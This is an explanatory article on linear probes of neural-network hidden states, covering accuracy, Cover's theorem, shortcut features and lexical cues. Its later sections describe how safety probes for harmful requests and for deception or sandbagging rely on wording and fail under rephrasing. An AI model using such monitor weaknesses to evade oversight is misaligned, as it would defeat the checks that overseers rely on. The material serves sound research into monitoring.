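# Ceiling effects and shortcut features in linear probe accuracy for neural networks

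## What a linear probe is and what its accuracy measures

A linear probe is a simple classifier that researchers train on a neural network's internal activations to find out whether they carry information about some property, such as whether a word is a noun or a verb, whether a statement is true, or whether a request is harmful. Training adjusts only the probe and leaves the network unchanged. If the probe then labels new examples correctly, researchers usually take this as evidence that the network represents the property. Reported accuracies are often close to 100 per cent, but the strength of this evidence depends on whether something else in the data could have produced the same accuracy.

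### Tokens, layers and hidden states

Before a language model processes text, a tokenizer splits it into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For example, one common tokenizer splits "unhappiness" into "un", "h" and "appiness" (Keller and Eisenmann, 2026, *Understanding Large Language Models*). The model turns each token into a vector, which is a list of numbers, and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. In each layer, a mechanism called attention mixes information from earlier tokens into the current token's vector. The vector for "bat" may therefore lose its animal-related features if "baseball" came earlier in the sentence.

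A hidden state is the vector for one token at one layer. Llama-3.1-8B, an open model from Meta used in many probing papers, has 32 layers, and each of its hidden states contains 4,096 numbers. To probe a whole statement, researchers often use the hidden state of its last token, because tokens in models like Llama can't attend to later tokens, so only the last one can draw on the whole statement.

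### Fitting and scoring a probe

An experiment in *Hallucination Is Linearly Decodable from Mid-Layer Hidden States in Quantized LLMs* (Aiersilan, 2026) is a simple example of the procedure. Aiersilan assembled 400 short statements about capitals, chemical symbols, books and planets, half of them true and half false. Each true statement and its false partner share a prompt and differ in one substantive token. For example, "The capital of France is" is followed by "Paris" in one and "Berlin" in the other. True statements are labeled 1 and false ones 0. Aiersilan then ran each statement through the frozen network once and saved the last token's hidden state at every layer. For Llama-3.1-8B, this gives a table of 400 rows and 4,096 columns at each layer, with a label for each row.

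The probe is a logistic regression on that table:

$$p(y=1 \mid h) = \sigma(w \cdot h + b), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

Here $h$ is the hidden state, $w$ holds one weight for each of its numbers, $b$ is a constant, and $\sigma$ squeezes the weighted sum into a probability between 0 and 1. Training looks for the $w$ and $b$ that minimise the cross-entropy loss,

$$-\sum_i \big[\,y_i \log p_i + (1-y_i)\log(1-p_i)\,\big]$$

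which is largest for predictions that are confident and wrong. In geometric terms the probe places a flat boundary through the space of hidden states, and $w$ is the direction perpendicular to it. Hence the phrase "truth direction", which Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026), in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, define as exactly this vector. A property with more than two values needs one weight vector per value.

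A probe's accuracy has to be measured on examples that were not used to fit it. Aiersilan trained on 70 per cent of the statements, set aside 10 per cent for validation and tested on the remaining 20 per cent. With 280 training statements and 4,096 weights, a linear classifier can almost always fit the training labels perfectly, even if they are random. Only accuracy on the 80 test statements is informative, and those statements may not be fully independent of the training statements. Aiersilan's lists contain 78 entries, enough for only 156 of the 400 statements at two per fact. Some facts therefore probably recur, and a split that balances only the classes can put the same fact in both the training and test sets.

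Accuracy is the share of test examples that the probe labels correctly, usually with a cut-off at a probability of 0.5. AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) needs no cut-off. It is the probability that a randomly chosen positive example gets a higher score than a randomly chosen negative one, so 0.5 is chance, 1.0 is a perfect ranking, and a value below 0.5 means the ranking is reversed. A probe can have a high AUROC and a lower accuracy because only accuracy depends on the cut-off. On statements about capitals and similar facts, Aiersilan's linear probe for Llama reached an AUROC of 1.00, to two decimals, at its best layer but an accuracy of 0.933, or about five mistakes in 80. The probe ranked nearly every true statement above nearly every false one, but the cut-off was in the wrong place.

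Both scores also depend on where the test examples come from. Probes often perform poorly under distribution shift, a systematic difference between the data they were trained on and the data they are later applied to. Poulis and colleagues trained probes on plain sentences such as "The city of Paris is in France". Probes from layer 4 of Llama-3.1-8B onwards were nearly perfect on held-out sentences of the same kind. But on negated sentences such as "The city of Paris is not in Australia", the probes from layers 4 to 10 had an AUROC of about 0, so they almost always ranked false statements above true ones. A probe that detected whether the city and the country belong together, regardless of the "not", would produce this result. The failure disappeared in the middle layers.

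### Origins and current uses

The name "probe" goes back to Alain and Bengio's *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes* (2016), a study of networks that classify images. They compared their probes to thermometers placed at many points in a network to take readings without changing it. In ResNet-50, an image classifier, the probes' error fell almost steadily with depth, from 94 per cent after the first block of layers to 31 per cent after the last.

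Researchers in language processing had arrived at the same method independently. According to Belinkov's review *Probing Classifiers* (2021), the earliest examples are probably from 2015, when Köhn and Gupta and colleagues, in separate papers, trained classifiers on word vectors to predict grammatical and semantic properties. Work on translation systems and sentence vectors followed in 2016. Neuroscientists use an older, related method, multi-voxel pattern analysis, which applies linear classifiers to brain scans. Keller and Eisenmann note that a typical scan averages over hundreds of thousands of neurons at each point, whereas every activation in an artificial network can be inspected.

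Researchers have since trained probes to detect more complex properties. Aiersilan's probes for truth had AUROCs between 0.904 and 1.000 across three models and four datasets. In *Linear Probes Detect Task Format, Not Reasoning Mode*, Sahoo, Jain and colleagues (2026) trained a probe that told deductive, inductive and abductive reasoning tasks apart with 100 per cent accuracy, then argued that it was detecting the format of the tasks rather than the mode of reasoning.

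Probes are also used in products. Kramár, Engels and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2026) developed probes that flag requests for help with cyberattacks, described in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*. Their findings informed the probes that now run in Gemini, Google's main language model. A probe adds only a small calculation because the model already computes its hidden states. The best probes, which were more elaborate than linear ones, performed about as well as a second language model used as a monitor, at less than a ten-thousandth of the price. Distribution shift was the main obstacle here too, since probes trained on short prompts did poorly on long ones.

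### What a high score can support

Researchers draw up to three conclusions from high probe accuracy: that the property can be decoded from the hidden state, that the network has computed more about the property than can be predicted from the input words alone, and that the network uses the property. Each conclusion requires different evidence.

Decodability is the most modest of these, but it still depends on several choices. Hewitt (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes*, requires that the hidden states contain features that predict the property, and that a particular family of functions, such as linear ones, can extract them after a particular kind of training on a particular dataset. The result must also hold on new examples and beat what some baseline representation would have given. Belinkov gives the example of a probe that scores 87.8, which nobody can call high or low without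 a comparison. Even an untrained network can be a strong baseline. When Alain and Bengio attached probes to an image classifier with random weights, the error in recognising handwritten digits fell from 8 to 2 per cent across its layers. *Model Internals Speak Volumes* (2026) treats probe accuracy as a measure of decodability alone.

A probe can predict a property accurately even if the network has not computed that property. Hewitt compares this to training a classifier to recognise objects in a camera's pictures, which doesn't mean the camera has learned to recognise objects. Similarly, a language model's hidden states carry a lot of information about the input words, and if those words are enough to predict the label, a probe can succeed without any further computation by the network.

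Sahoo and colleagues' probe scored 100 per cent at distinguishing deductive, inductive and abductive tasks, but each type came from a different benchmark, so a probe that only recognised the benchmark would have scored the same. The group then subtracted from the hidden states whatever a linear regression could predict from the benchmark, the number of answer options and the length of the response. Accuracy dropped to about 33.5 per cent, with chance at 33.3, and they concluded that the separation was entirely due to format. The test cannot establish this, because benchmark and label coincide exactly. The subtraction therefore removes any difference between the class averages, whatever its cause, and a linear probe would have fallen to chance even if the network had computed the type of reasoning. The experiment does establish that the original 100 per cent accuracy is compatible with either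 explanation.

When a property becomes decodable only in later layers, the earlier layers may have been computing it, or information about the input may only then have reached the position where the probe sits. Poulis and colleagues found that the truth of simple factual sentences was decodable early, while the correctness of equations such as "(37 + 15) - 4 = 48" became decodable much later, which fits other evidence that models do arithmetic in their middle and late layers. The second explanation may account for the results of Sahoo and colleagues, whose probe started near chance and reached 100 per cent only at layer 32 of 40, although the wording of a task reveals its benchmark from the start. They read the last token of a uniform prompt, which is presumably the same token every time and in the first layers has taken in little of the preceding text.

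The claim that the network uses the property is a causal claim, and a probe provides only weak evidence for it. Belinkov observes that the network and the probe are trained in separate steps, and that the network's own task plays no part in training the probe. *Representation in large language models* (2025) discusses a criterion from Harding under which activations count as representing something only if the system uses the information in them for its task. Experimenters test for such use by altering the hidden states, and they often find little evidence of it. In *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers*, Sharma, Dawes and Raval (2026) removed a decodable signal from small networks with almost no effect on their behaviour. In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) found only about 12 per cent overlap between the features most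 aligned with a truth probe and those to which the model's answers were most sensitive.

A probe that monitors for harmful requests only needs the relevant information to be decodable from the model's activations, provided that the probe stays accurate when it moves from training data to real users. A paper about how a model reasons also needs to show that the model uses that information.

### Why the classifier is linear

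A more flexible classifier, such as a small neural network, would often score higher. But Hewitt argues that if the hidden states preserve the whole sentence, a sufficiently complex probe can find in them any property that could be found in the sentence, and its success then reflects the probe's own learning. A linear probe can only compute a weighted sum of the numbers in the hidden state, so any property it finds must already be encoded there in a simple form. Hewitt and Liang's experiments with random labels also showed that flexible probes memorise individual words more readily, which they measured as low selectivity.

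Alain and Bengio chose linear probes for a related reason. By the data processing inequality, a theorem of information theory, no layer can contain more information about the input's label than the layer before it. Their probes still improved with depth because the information became easier to read. They compare a photograph of a lion with a printout of computer code that holds at least as much information; a person could recognize the danger in time only from the photograph. The last layer of an image classifier is itself a linear classifier, so a linear probe shows how far an earlier layer has already put its information into the form the last layer needs. Linear probes are also practical because fitting them is a convex problem, so training cannot get stuck in a poor local solution.

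Others take the opposite view. Pimentel and colleagues, cited by Belinkov, argued in 2020 that the most powerful probe available gives the best estimate of how much information the hidden states hold. They are right about that, but the amount of information is different from how easily it can be read, and according to *Model Internals Speak Volumes* the field still had no consensus in late 2026. In some settings the choice of probe barely matters. Aiersilan's small neural networks beat the linear probes by at most 0.01 AUROC in all twelve combinations of model and dataset, though in several of these both kinds of probe scored 0.998 or above, which left almost no room for a difference.

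### Shortcut features and ceiling effects

Even a linear probe can rely on the wrong feature, because it gives weight to whatever helps predict the label. A shortcut feature is one that predicts the label in the data at hand but is not the property the probe is meant to detect. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (2020) gives a toy example in which a network meant to classify objects by shape uses their location in the picture instead, and its accuracy falls to chance once location no longer predicts the label.

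A ceiling effect occurs when scores are so close to the maximum that differences between them no longer show. For Llama, Aiersilan's small neural networks did best at layers 14, 15 and 17 on the three natural-language datasets, and at layer 28 on simple statements about topics such as capitals. The layer 28 result means little because several late layers reached an AUROC of about 1.000, so the choice among them was arbitrary.

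## How a linear classifier comes to rely on a shortcut

### Perfect accuracy on the training data

Thomas Cover's counting theorem of 1965 gives the exact conditions under which a linear classifier can fit even random training labels perfectly. Suppose that $n$ points lie in a space of $d$ dimensions and that each has a positive or a negative label. There are $2^n$ possible labellings, and the number for which a flat boundary can separate the positive points from the negative ones is

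$$C = 2\sum_{i=0}^{d}\binom{n-1}{i}$$

The theorem assumes that the points are in general position, which means that no three lie on a line, no four on a plane, and so on up to the dimension of the space.

Orhan (2014), in *Cover's Function Counting Theorem (1965)*, proves the theorem by adding one point at a time. Any boundary that separates the old points puts the new point on one side or the other, so each separable labelling of the old points extends to at least one separable labelling of the larger set. It extends to two if a separating boundary can pass through the new point, because a tiny shift then puts the point on either side. Forcing the boundary through a fixed point removes one dimension. The number of separable labellings for $n+1$ points is therefore the number for $n$ points plus the number for $n$ points in one dimension fewer, and repeating this step gives the sum above.

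If no three points in a plane lie on one line, a line can separate all 8 labellings of three points, 14 of the 16 labellings of four points, and 32 of the 64 labellings of six. When the four points are the corners of a square, the two exceptions are the labellings that give one diagonal pair of corners one label and the other pair the other label. For $n$ points in general position in $d$ dimensions, every labelling is separable when $n$ is at most $d+1$, and exactly half are separable when $n = 2(d+1)$. Cover (1964), in *Classification and Generalization Capabilities of Linear Threshold Units*, showed that in high dimensions the separable fraction drops from nearly all to almost none as $n$ goes from slightly below $2(d+1)$ to slightly above it.

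With hidden states of 5,120 numbers, a linear probe can generally separate any labelling of up to 5,121 training examples, and half of all labellings of 10,242. A probe trained on 600 examples can therefore separate them perfectly whatever the labels mean, so 100 per cent accuracy on the training data is no evidence that the hidden states encode the property. Training can still miss the perfect boundary if it penalises large weights heavily, and no perfect boundary exists if two examples with different labels have identical hidden states.

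In *Intention Collapse*, Vera (2026) trained probes to predict whether a language model would answer a question correctly, using its hidden states just before it wrote the first token. Each probe had only 120 training questions but tens of thousands of inputs, because Vera joined the hidden states of several layers into one vector. When the model Mistral-7B answered school mathematics problems directly, the probe had an AUROC of 1.00 on the training questions and 0.57 on the test questions. A probe trained on shuffled labels scored 0.53. The 95 per cent confidence interval for the 0.57 is wide, from 0.37 to 0.79, probably because Mistral got only 11 per cent of the problems right, which leaves four or five correct answers among 40 test questions. On a multiple-choice benchmark, two more probes for Mistral both had a training AUROC of 1.00, but their test AUROCs were 0.86 and 0.48.

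A new point is ambiguous if one boundary that fits the training data perfectly puts it on the positive side and another puts it on the negative side. Cover also showed that every new point in general position is ambiguous when there are no more training points than dimensions. With 600 examples in 5,120 dimensions, fitting the training labels perfectly therefore never determines the prediction for a new hidden state. The prediction depends on which perfect boundary the training procedure finds, and so on which features separate the classes most strongly.

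### Why held-out accuracy is no protection

Testing on held-out examples exposes memorisation, as it did in Vera's experiment, but it can't expose a shortcut that is as common in the test set as in the training set. Splitting one dataset at random almost guarantees that the shortcut will be equally common in both.

The term "shortcut learning" comes from Geirhos and colleagues, who argued in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* that many failures of deep learning are symptoms of this one problem. They noted related problems in comparative psychology, education and linguistics. Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues (2023), in *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*, treat "shortcut" and "spurious" features as largely the same, though "spurious" more often refers to accidents of a badly built dataset and "shortcut" to features that a model picks up easily. According to *Deciphering Shortcut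 Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective* (2026), the field still lacks a unified formal definition.

A simplified version of the model that Hermann and colleagues use shows how a shortcut affects accuracy. Let the label $y$ be $+1$ or $-1$, equally often, and let the hidden state contain just two features:

$$x_c = y + \varepsilon_c, \qquad x_s = 3y + \varepsilon_s$$

Here $x_c$ is the concept the probe is meant to detect, $x_s$ is the shortcut, and the two noise terms are independent and normally distributed with variance 1. The class means are $\pm 1$ for the concept and $\pm 3$ for the shortcut.

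The best possible classifier compares how probable the observed values are under each label. For a feature with class means $\pm\mu$ and unit noise, the logarithm of that ratio is

$$-\frac{(x-\mu)^2}{2}+\frac{(x+\mu)^2}{2} = 2\mu x$$

Because the features are independent given the label, their contributions add up to $2x_c + 6x_s$. Only the sign of this sum matters for the decision, so we can divide it by 2 to get the score $s = x_c + 3x_s$, with optimal weights 1 and 3. Logistic regression finds the same boundary if it has enough data.

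The noise in $s$ has variance $1^2 + 3^2 = 10$, so its standard deviation is $\sqrt{10}$, or about 3.16. For a positive example with the shortcut intact, the mean of $s$ is $1 + 3 \times 3 = 10$. The classifier is right when $s$ is above zero, which has probability $\Phi(10/\sqrt{10})$, where $\Phi(z)$ is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below $z$. Negative examples give the same figure by symmetry. Changing the shortcut in the test data changes only the mean:

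| Test data | Mean score of a positive example | Mean divided by $\sqrt{10}$ | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shortcut as in training | 1 + 9 = 10 | 3.16 | 99.9 per cent |
| Shortcut has mean 0 for both classes | 1 + 0 = 1 | 0.32 | 62 per cent |
| Shortcut reversed | 1 − 9 = −8 | −2.53 | 0.6 per cent |

A classifier that used only the concept would score $\Phi(1)$, or 84 per cent, in all three cases. When the shortcut carries no signal, the probe does worse, because it still gives the shortcut's noise three times the weight it gives the concept. The 62 per cent figure assumes that the shortcut's values now cluster around zero. If they still cluster around 3 and −3 but no longer depend on the label, the shortcut is intact in half the examples and reversed in the other half, and accuracy averages 50 per cent. The reversed case resembles the early-layer probes of Poulis and colleagues, which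 ranked almost all false negated sentences above true ones.

Training has worked as intended, since the weights are optimal for the training distribution. More data from that distribution would only bring them closer to the ratio of 1 to 3. One can hardly tell from the held-out score whether the concept contributed, because the shortcut alone would give 99.87 per cent and both features together give 99.92 per cent.

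### Shortcuts that bring no gain in accuracy

In this example, the probe needed the shortcut to reach 99.9 per cent accuracy. *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection* (Kumar, Tan and Sharma, 2022) proves that a probe can use other features even when the concept alone is enough for 100 per cent.

The setting is deliberately favourable to the probe. The network is frozen, and each coordinate of its hidden state either changes when the concept changes or belongs to some other task. The concept coordinates separate the training labels perfectly. The probe maximises the margin, the distance from the boundary to the nearest training examples. A "clean" probe would use only the concept coordinates. But if the other coordinates can separate by label only the examples nearest to the clean probe's boundary, the maximum-margin probe still gives those coordinates a non-zero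 weight.

The proof works by tilting the clean boundary slightly towards the other coordinates. This increases the distance from the boundary to the nearest examples, and if the tilt is small enough, the remaining examples stay further from the boundary than the old margin. The tilted boundary therefore has a larger margin than the clean one.

A four-point example shows the effect. Each point's first coordinate is the concept and its second is an unrelated feature. The positive examples are at (1, 1) and (3, −1), and the negative examples are at (−1, −1) and (−3, 1). A probe that uses only the concept has a margin of 1. A probe that weights both features equally has a margin of $\sqrt{2}$, about 1.41, which is the largest possible for a linear boundary. Yet the second feature has the same sign as the label in only two of the four examples, so its sign predicts the label no better than chance.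 The equal-weight probe misclassifies a new positive example at (1, −2), although its concept value has the right sign.

The result matters for ordinary probes because, under mild conditions, logistic regression trained for long enough on separable data approaches the maximum-margin boundary. By Cover's theorem, data in general position are separable whenever there are fewer examples than dimensions. But the lemma establishes only that the extra weight isn't zero. Its size depends on the data, and weight penalties or early stopping can change it.

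Kumar and colleagues mainly studied methods that use a probe to delete a concept, such as gender, from a network's hidden states. One of these, iterative null-space projection, trains a linear probe, removes the direction the probe found, and repeats. If that direction is tilted toward features of the main task, each removal also damages those features. To test for this, they first trained classifiers that did not use the concept, so that a correct removal would leave their accuracy unchanged. One classifier judged whether one sentence contradicts another, and the concept was the presence of negation words such as "nobody" and "never", which often accompany contradictions. Two others classified tweets, with the author's gender or race as the concept.

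After the removal, the contradiction classifier fell to chance accuracy whenever the concept and the task label were correlated, and the two tweet classifiers fell below 60 per cent. The final collapse is weak evidence by itself, because enough projections eventually erase everything, as a second theorem in the paper states. But accuracy fell faster when the correlation was higher, which fits a tilted probe. The paper also measured the tilt more directly in a synthetic dataset, where sentence length was the concept and the task was to find number words. It compared the probe's accuracy on examples that break the usual correlation with a clean probe's accuracy on the same examples. The resulting measure of reliance on the wrong feature came close to its maximum of 1 in the early rounds.

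These results also undermine amnesic probing, which removes a concept in this way and treats a drop in performance as a sign that the network was using it. Amnesic probing would have indicated that all these classifiers used the concept, when by design none did.

Kumar and colleagues also trained the contradiction classifier jointly with a negation probe, to stop the probe from detecting negation in the hidden states. The probe's accuracy fell only to about the proportion of examples on which the contradiction and negation labels agreed. The features used to classify contradiction would produce that accuracy on their own, even if the hidden states no longer encoded negation.

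### Why simple features take up more of the hidden state

In the lemma, the hidden states are given. Networks also tend to encode simple features more prominently than complex ones, and many shortcuts are simple.

Hermann and Lampinen (2020), in *What shapes feature representations?*, generated images of objects with independently chosen shapes, textures and colours, and trained linear probes on the upper layers of two image classifiers. Before the networks were trained, probes could already detect all three features well above chance. Colour was the easiest, then shape, then texture. The researchers then trained the networks on images in which two features each predicted the label perfectly. The feature that was easier to decode before training was also easier to decode afterwards, and the other feature sometimes became less decodable than it had been before training.

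A network can rely more on a less predictive feature if that feature is easier to compute. In another experiment, Hermann and Lampinen gave a small network a linear feature and a harder one that required combining inputs nonlinearly. The harder feature matched the label 90 per cent of the time, but the network relied more on the linear one even when it matched only 80 per cent of the time. Probes could read the linear feature fairly well when it didn't predict the label at all, but they could read the harder one reliably only when the network was using it. Hidden states can therefore contain simple features that are irrelevant to the network's task, and a probe can use them.

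An easy feature can explain much more of the variance in a network's representations than a hard one, even when the network has learned both. Lampinen, Chan and Hermann (2024), in *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more*, trained networks to predict two independent features through separate outputs. The easy feature was the value of one binary input, and the hard one was whether the sum of four others was odd. The network predicted both with 100 per cent accuracy on new data. A follow-up by Lampinen, Chan and colleagues (2025), *Representation biases*, reports that the easy feature explained over 50 per cent of the variance in the layer before the output, while the hard one explained only about 5 per cent.

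Simple features appear to take up more variance than hard ones for two reasons. The first is that networks learn simple features earlier, and features learned earlier take up more variance. When Lampinen and colleagues trained the network on the hard feature first, the gap narrowed but did not close. The second is that a network can compute a nonlinear feature through several intermediate steps, which spread its variance over many directions. When the researchers counted the variance from all the patterns of the relevant inputs, the gap vanished in networks that had learned the hard feature first.

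They then trained new classifiers on the frozen hidden states, which makes this experiment the closest to ordinary probing. The new label depended equally on the easy and the hard feature, so an optimal classifier would have given them equal weight. The classifiers used both equally when both features were weak predictors, but relied mostly on the easy one when both were strong. Linear and nonlinear classifiers behaved alike.

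This result is in some tension with that of Hermann and colleagues, who distinguished how well a feature predicts the label (predictivity) from how easily a network can extract it (availability). In their experiments, networks with a nonlinear hidden layer relied too much on the more available feature, sometimes even when it was the worse predictor, and this bias was stronger in deeper networks. Linear models showed little of it. The results may differ because of how predictive the features were. Hermann and colleagues never set predictivity above 90 per cent, while the bias that Lampinen and colleagues found grew as predictivity rose. When the easy feature already classifies nearly every example correctly, few errors remain to increase the weight on the hard one. *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK* (2026) found that a shortcut's measured availability rose with its correlation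 with the true label, so availability and predictivity are not independent.

The preference for simple features also has exceptions. Lampinen and colleagues found that ResNets, a common type of image classifier, represented shape more strongly than colour in one task even though colour was easier to learn. In small networks, one combination of training methods slightly favoured the hard feature. Most of this work uses small networks and artificial data, so it does not show how strong the preference is in a large language model.

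In *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection*, Yoo and Skapars (2026) trained a probe on role-played deception by Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and tested it on three other deception datasets, where its AUROC ranged from 0.61 to 0.87. They then reduced the hidden states to the 100 directions along which the role-play data varied most (its top principal components). Probes trained on the other datasets within these directions scored 0.87 to 0.95. The 100 directions therefore contained the information needed to detect deception in the other datasets, but the original probe had learned a direction that transferred less well.

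Yoo and Skapars next searched the 100 directions for a subset on which a probe trained only on the role-play data would transfer well. With 8 to 15 directions, the probe performed nearly as well as probes trained on the new datasets. This result is an upper limit, because the search used labels from those datasets. A probe using the same number of highest-variance directions did much worse on the two harder datasets. The directions that the original probe weighted most heavily transferred no better than the full hidden state.

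A language model that had not seen the new datasets then rated each direction by how general a contrast its most extreme examples suggested. A probe restricted to the 19 top-rated directions closed 78 per cent of the gap to the upper limit on reports about insider trading, but only 25 per cent on sandbagging (deliberate underperformance). Yoo and Skapars conclude that the original probe relied on surface features of the role-play data. The transfer scores fit that explanation, but the interpretations of individual directions come from the rating model's descriptions, and Yoo and Skapars did not test them by altering the hidden states.

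## Words as cues

In most datasets of harmful and harmless requests, the two classes use different vocabularies. A probe can therefore score well by detecting a lexical cue, a shortcut feature defined by the presence of particular words. Experiments on lexical cues can support three findings. Sufficiency means that the words alone would produce the probe's score. Reliance means that the probe uses the words. Absence means that the network's hidden states do not encode the concept.

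Words alone may be enough to reach a probe's score even if the probe reaches it in another way. A probe may also rely on words even though the hidden states encode the concept. For example, Yoo and Skapars' deception probe transferred poorly even though the hidden states contained the information a better probe needed.

### When the vocabulary is enough

*False Sense of Security* (Wang, Wei and colleagues, 2025) trained probes to separate harmful from harmless prompts in Gemma, Llama and Qwen chat models with 4 to 72 billion parameters. Each probe was a support vector machine, a classifier that separates classes by the widest possible margin, and took the last token's hidden state in the last layer as input. Each experiment paired one harmful dataset with one harmless dataset and kept 20 per cent of the examples for testing. Accuracy was above 98 per cent for every pair.

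They then gave the same training and test examples to naive Bayes classifiers, which have no access to a language model and only count words. For a prompt in which the word $w$ occurs $n_w$ times, such a classifier computes

$$\log\frac{P(\text{harmful})}{P(\text{harmless})} + \sum_w n_w \log\frac{P(w \mid \text{harmful})}{P(w \mid \text{harmless})}$$

and labels the prompt harmful if the result is above zero. The word probabilities are simply frequencies in the training prompts. Suppose that "hack" makes up one in 1,000 words of the harmful prompts and one in 20,000 words of the harmless ones. Each occurrence then adds $\log 20$, about 3, while a word that is equally common in both classes adds nothing. The classifier is "naive" because it treats the words as independent of one another. Like a linear probe, it computes a weighted sum, but of word counts instead of activations. Wang and colleagues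 also tried counts of two and three adjacent words (n-grams), which capture phrases such as "how to make".

Naive Bayes scored between 84 and 100 per cent, and above 95 per cent for most combinations. On the datasets where it came close to the probes, this is evidence that word counts are enough to reach such accuracy. Where it reached only 84 per cent, the probe must have used something that these word counts miss, though not necessarily harmfulness. Probes at the very start of the network, where little processing has happened, already reached 94 to 98 per cent in the three models that Wang and colleagues tested this way.

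A classifier can also do well on tests of grammar using vocabulary alone. In edge probing tests, a classifier reads the vectors of one or two stretches of a sentence and predicts a label, such as a word's part of speech or whether two phrases refer to the same person. Ray Choudhury and Kalra (2023), in *Implications of Annotation Artifacts in Edge Probing Test Datasets*, examined 17 such datasets and found that many test items also occur in the training data. If "Google" always has the label "organisation" in training, for example, a classifier can label it correctly in the test by memorising the word, without any information about its context.

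Memorising words that have only one label would solve 90 to 98 per cent of the test items in the three part-of-speech datasets. It would solve 71 per cent in one dataset for recognising names of people, places and organisations, and 87 per cent in another. It would solve far fewer items in tasks that depend on the relation between two phrases, with 37 per cent in one dataset on whether phrases refer to the same thing and only 3 per cent in classifying the relation between two nouns. How well memorisation works therefore depends on the dataset, and near-perfect accuracy at tagging parts of speech is much weaker evidence of grammatical knowledge than the same accuracy at classifying relations would be.

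Accuracy also depends on how researchers build the test set. In *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes*, Lee and Kondor (2026) tested a word-frequency classifier on texts that lacked the most distinctive training words, then on a balanced set in which positive and negative texts had similar vocabularies. Its performance fell in both tests. They also found that a small set of distinctive words characterised almost all the jailbreaks (prompts designed to get round a model's safeguards) in ToxicChat, a collection of user messages to a chatbot.

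### How much of the wording hidden states keep

Unlike a text classifier, which receives the words directly, a probe receives only hidden states, so it can use a lexical cue only if the network has kept some trace of it. Kunz and Kuhlmann (2020), in *Classifier Probes May Just Learn from Linear Context Features*, measured how much information about neighbouring words two early language models, BERT and ELMo, retain. ("Linear context" here means the words in their order, not a linear classifier.) They trained a classifier to use a single token's vector to predict the word one, two or three places away, out of a vocabulary of 8,282.

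In BERT, the classifier identified the next word correctly 62.3 per cent of the time at the best layer and the previous word 51.2 per cent of the time. Accuracy was about 24 per cent for words two places away and 15 per cent for words three places away. Before the first layer, where each vector has not yet received information from neighbouring words, accuracy was 6 to 12 per cent, which reflects how well a word's neighbours can be guessed from the word itself.

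These results undermine a common argument in probing research, that a classifier with access to only one token's vector can't combine information from several words, so if it predicts a grammatical property, the network must have computed that property. If the vector also contains the neighbouring words, the classifier can learn the task from them, for example by learning that a word between "the" and "is" is usually a noun. Kunz and Kuhlmann call this the context-only hypothesis and argue that anyone who claims to have found linguistic structure should be able to reject it.

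Their experiment shows that information about neighbouring words is available, which makes the hypothesis possible, but it doesn't show that grammatical probes rely on that information. A word-identity accuracy of 62 per cent also leaves many neighbours unidentified. They consider their figures conservative, because a classifier that confuses one form of a word with another may still have enough information for a grammatical task. However, their classifiers had a hidden layer of 64 units, so a linear probe might have recovered less.

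In a more recent study of larger models, *On the Persistent Effects of Lexicality in Large Language Models*, Rizwan, Haider and colleagues (2026) trained linear probes to identify each token from its own hidden state. They tested Llama 3.2, Gemma 3 and two models that turn texts into vectors for search and comparison. Accuracy was highest in the earliest layers and lowest around the middle of the network, then partly recovered before falling again near the end. So moving a probe to a later layer doesn't reliably reduce its access to the wording.

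Rizwan and colleagues compared the hidden states of a sentence, a paraphrase of it, and a distractor that shares most of its words but means something else. For example, "A black dog chases a white cat" shares more words with the distractor "A white dog chases a black cat" than with the paraphrase "The pale cat flees from the dark dog". A model passed a test if the hidden states of the sentence and its paraphrase were closer to each other than either was to the distractor's. Failures occurred at every depth but were most frequent in the middle layers, where individual tokens were also hardest to identify. Later layers did better, especially in chat models, but still often failed when the distractor changed only an attribute or a relation.

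Distance between hidden states depends on all their directions, whereas a linear probe can use just a few. A model that fails this test may therefore still encode the difference in meaning in some directions. The experiment is evidence that wording strongly influences hidden states throughout the network, so a probe is likely to rely on words wherever they predict the label.

### Evidence that probes rely on wording

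To test reliance, Wang and colleagues trained probes on harmless instructions from the Alpaca dataset together with one of two harmful datasets, BeaverTailsEval or ForbiddenQuestions. They then tested the probes on three datasets absent from training, one harmless (Dolly) and two harmful (HarmBench and AdvBench). The ranges below show accuracy in per cent across seven models.

| Harmful training data | Held-out examples of the same kind | Dolly (harmless) | HarmBench (harmful) | AdvBench (harmful) |
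|---|---|---|---|---|
| BeaverTailsEval | 99.2–100.0 | 79.2–87.6 | 10.5–30.5 | 12.1–43.4 |
| ForbiddenQuestions | 98.8–99.4 | 89.0–95.2 | 0.0–7.5 | 0.4–15.2 |

Each unseen dataset contains only one class. Accuracy on HarmBench is therefore recall, the share of harmful prompts that the probe flags, and random guessing would give about 50 per cent. A score near zero means that the cue the probe learned led it to classify almost every harmful prompt as harmless. A probe that called everything harmless would also score zero, but the ForbiddenQuestions probes flagged between 5 and 11 per cent of the harmless Dolly prompts. In six of the seven models, they flagged a smaller share of HarmBench than of Dolly. This means the cue had reversed, so the low scores do not show that the information was missing.

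The form of the prompts may explain the reversal. ForbiddenQuestions consists of questions, while Alpaca consists mostly of instructions such as "Give three tips for staying healthy". A probe that had learned to separate questions from instructions would do very well on held-out examples, but it would classify the harmful instructions in AdvBench and HarmBench as harmless and flag some of the harmless questions in Dolly. Wang and colleagues did not test this explanation directly, but their next experiments also point to phrasing.

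In these experiments, OpenAI's GPT-4o rewrote harmful prompts to make them harmless while keeping their grammar and length. "How to make a bomb", for example, became "How to make a bread". Probes trained on the original harmful prompts correctly classified only 8 to 37 per cent of the rewrites as harmless. The dangerous words were gone, so something in the rest of the sentence triggered the probes. The choice of classifier made little difference in the one model on which the group compared them, where logistic regression and a small neural network also classified only about 23 to 30 per cent of the rewrites correctly.

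GPT-4o then paraphrased the harmless rewrites, and the probes now classified 83 to 100 per cent of them as harmless. Wang and colleagues conclude that the probes depended heavily on "instructional patterns", meaning typical ways of wording a request.

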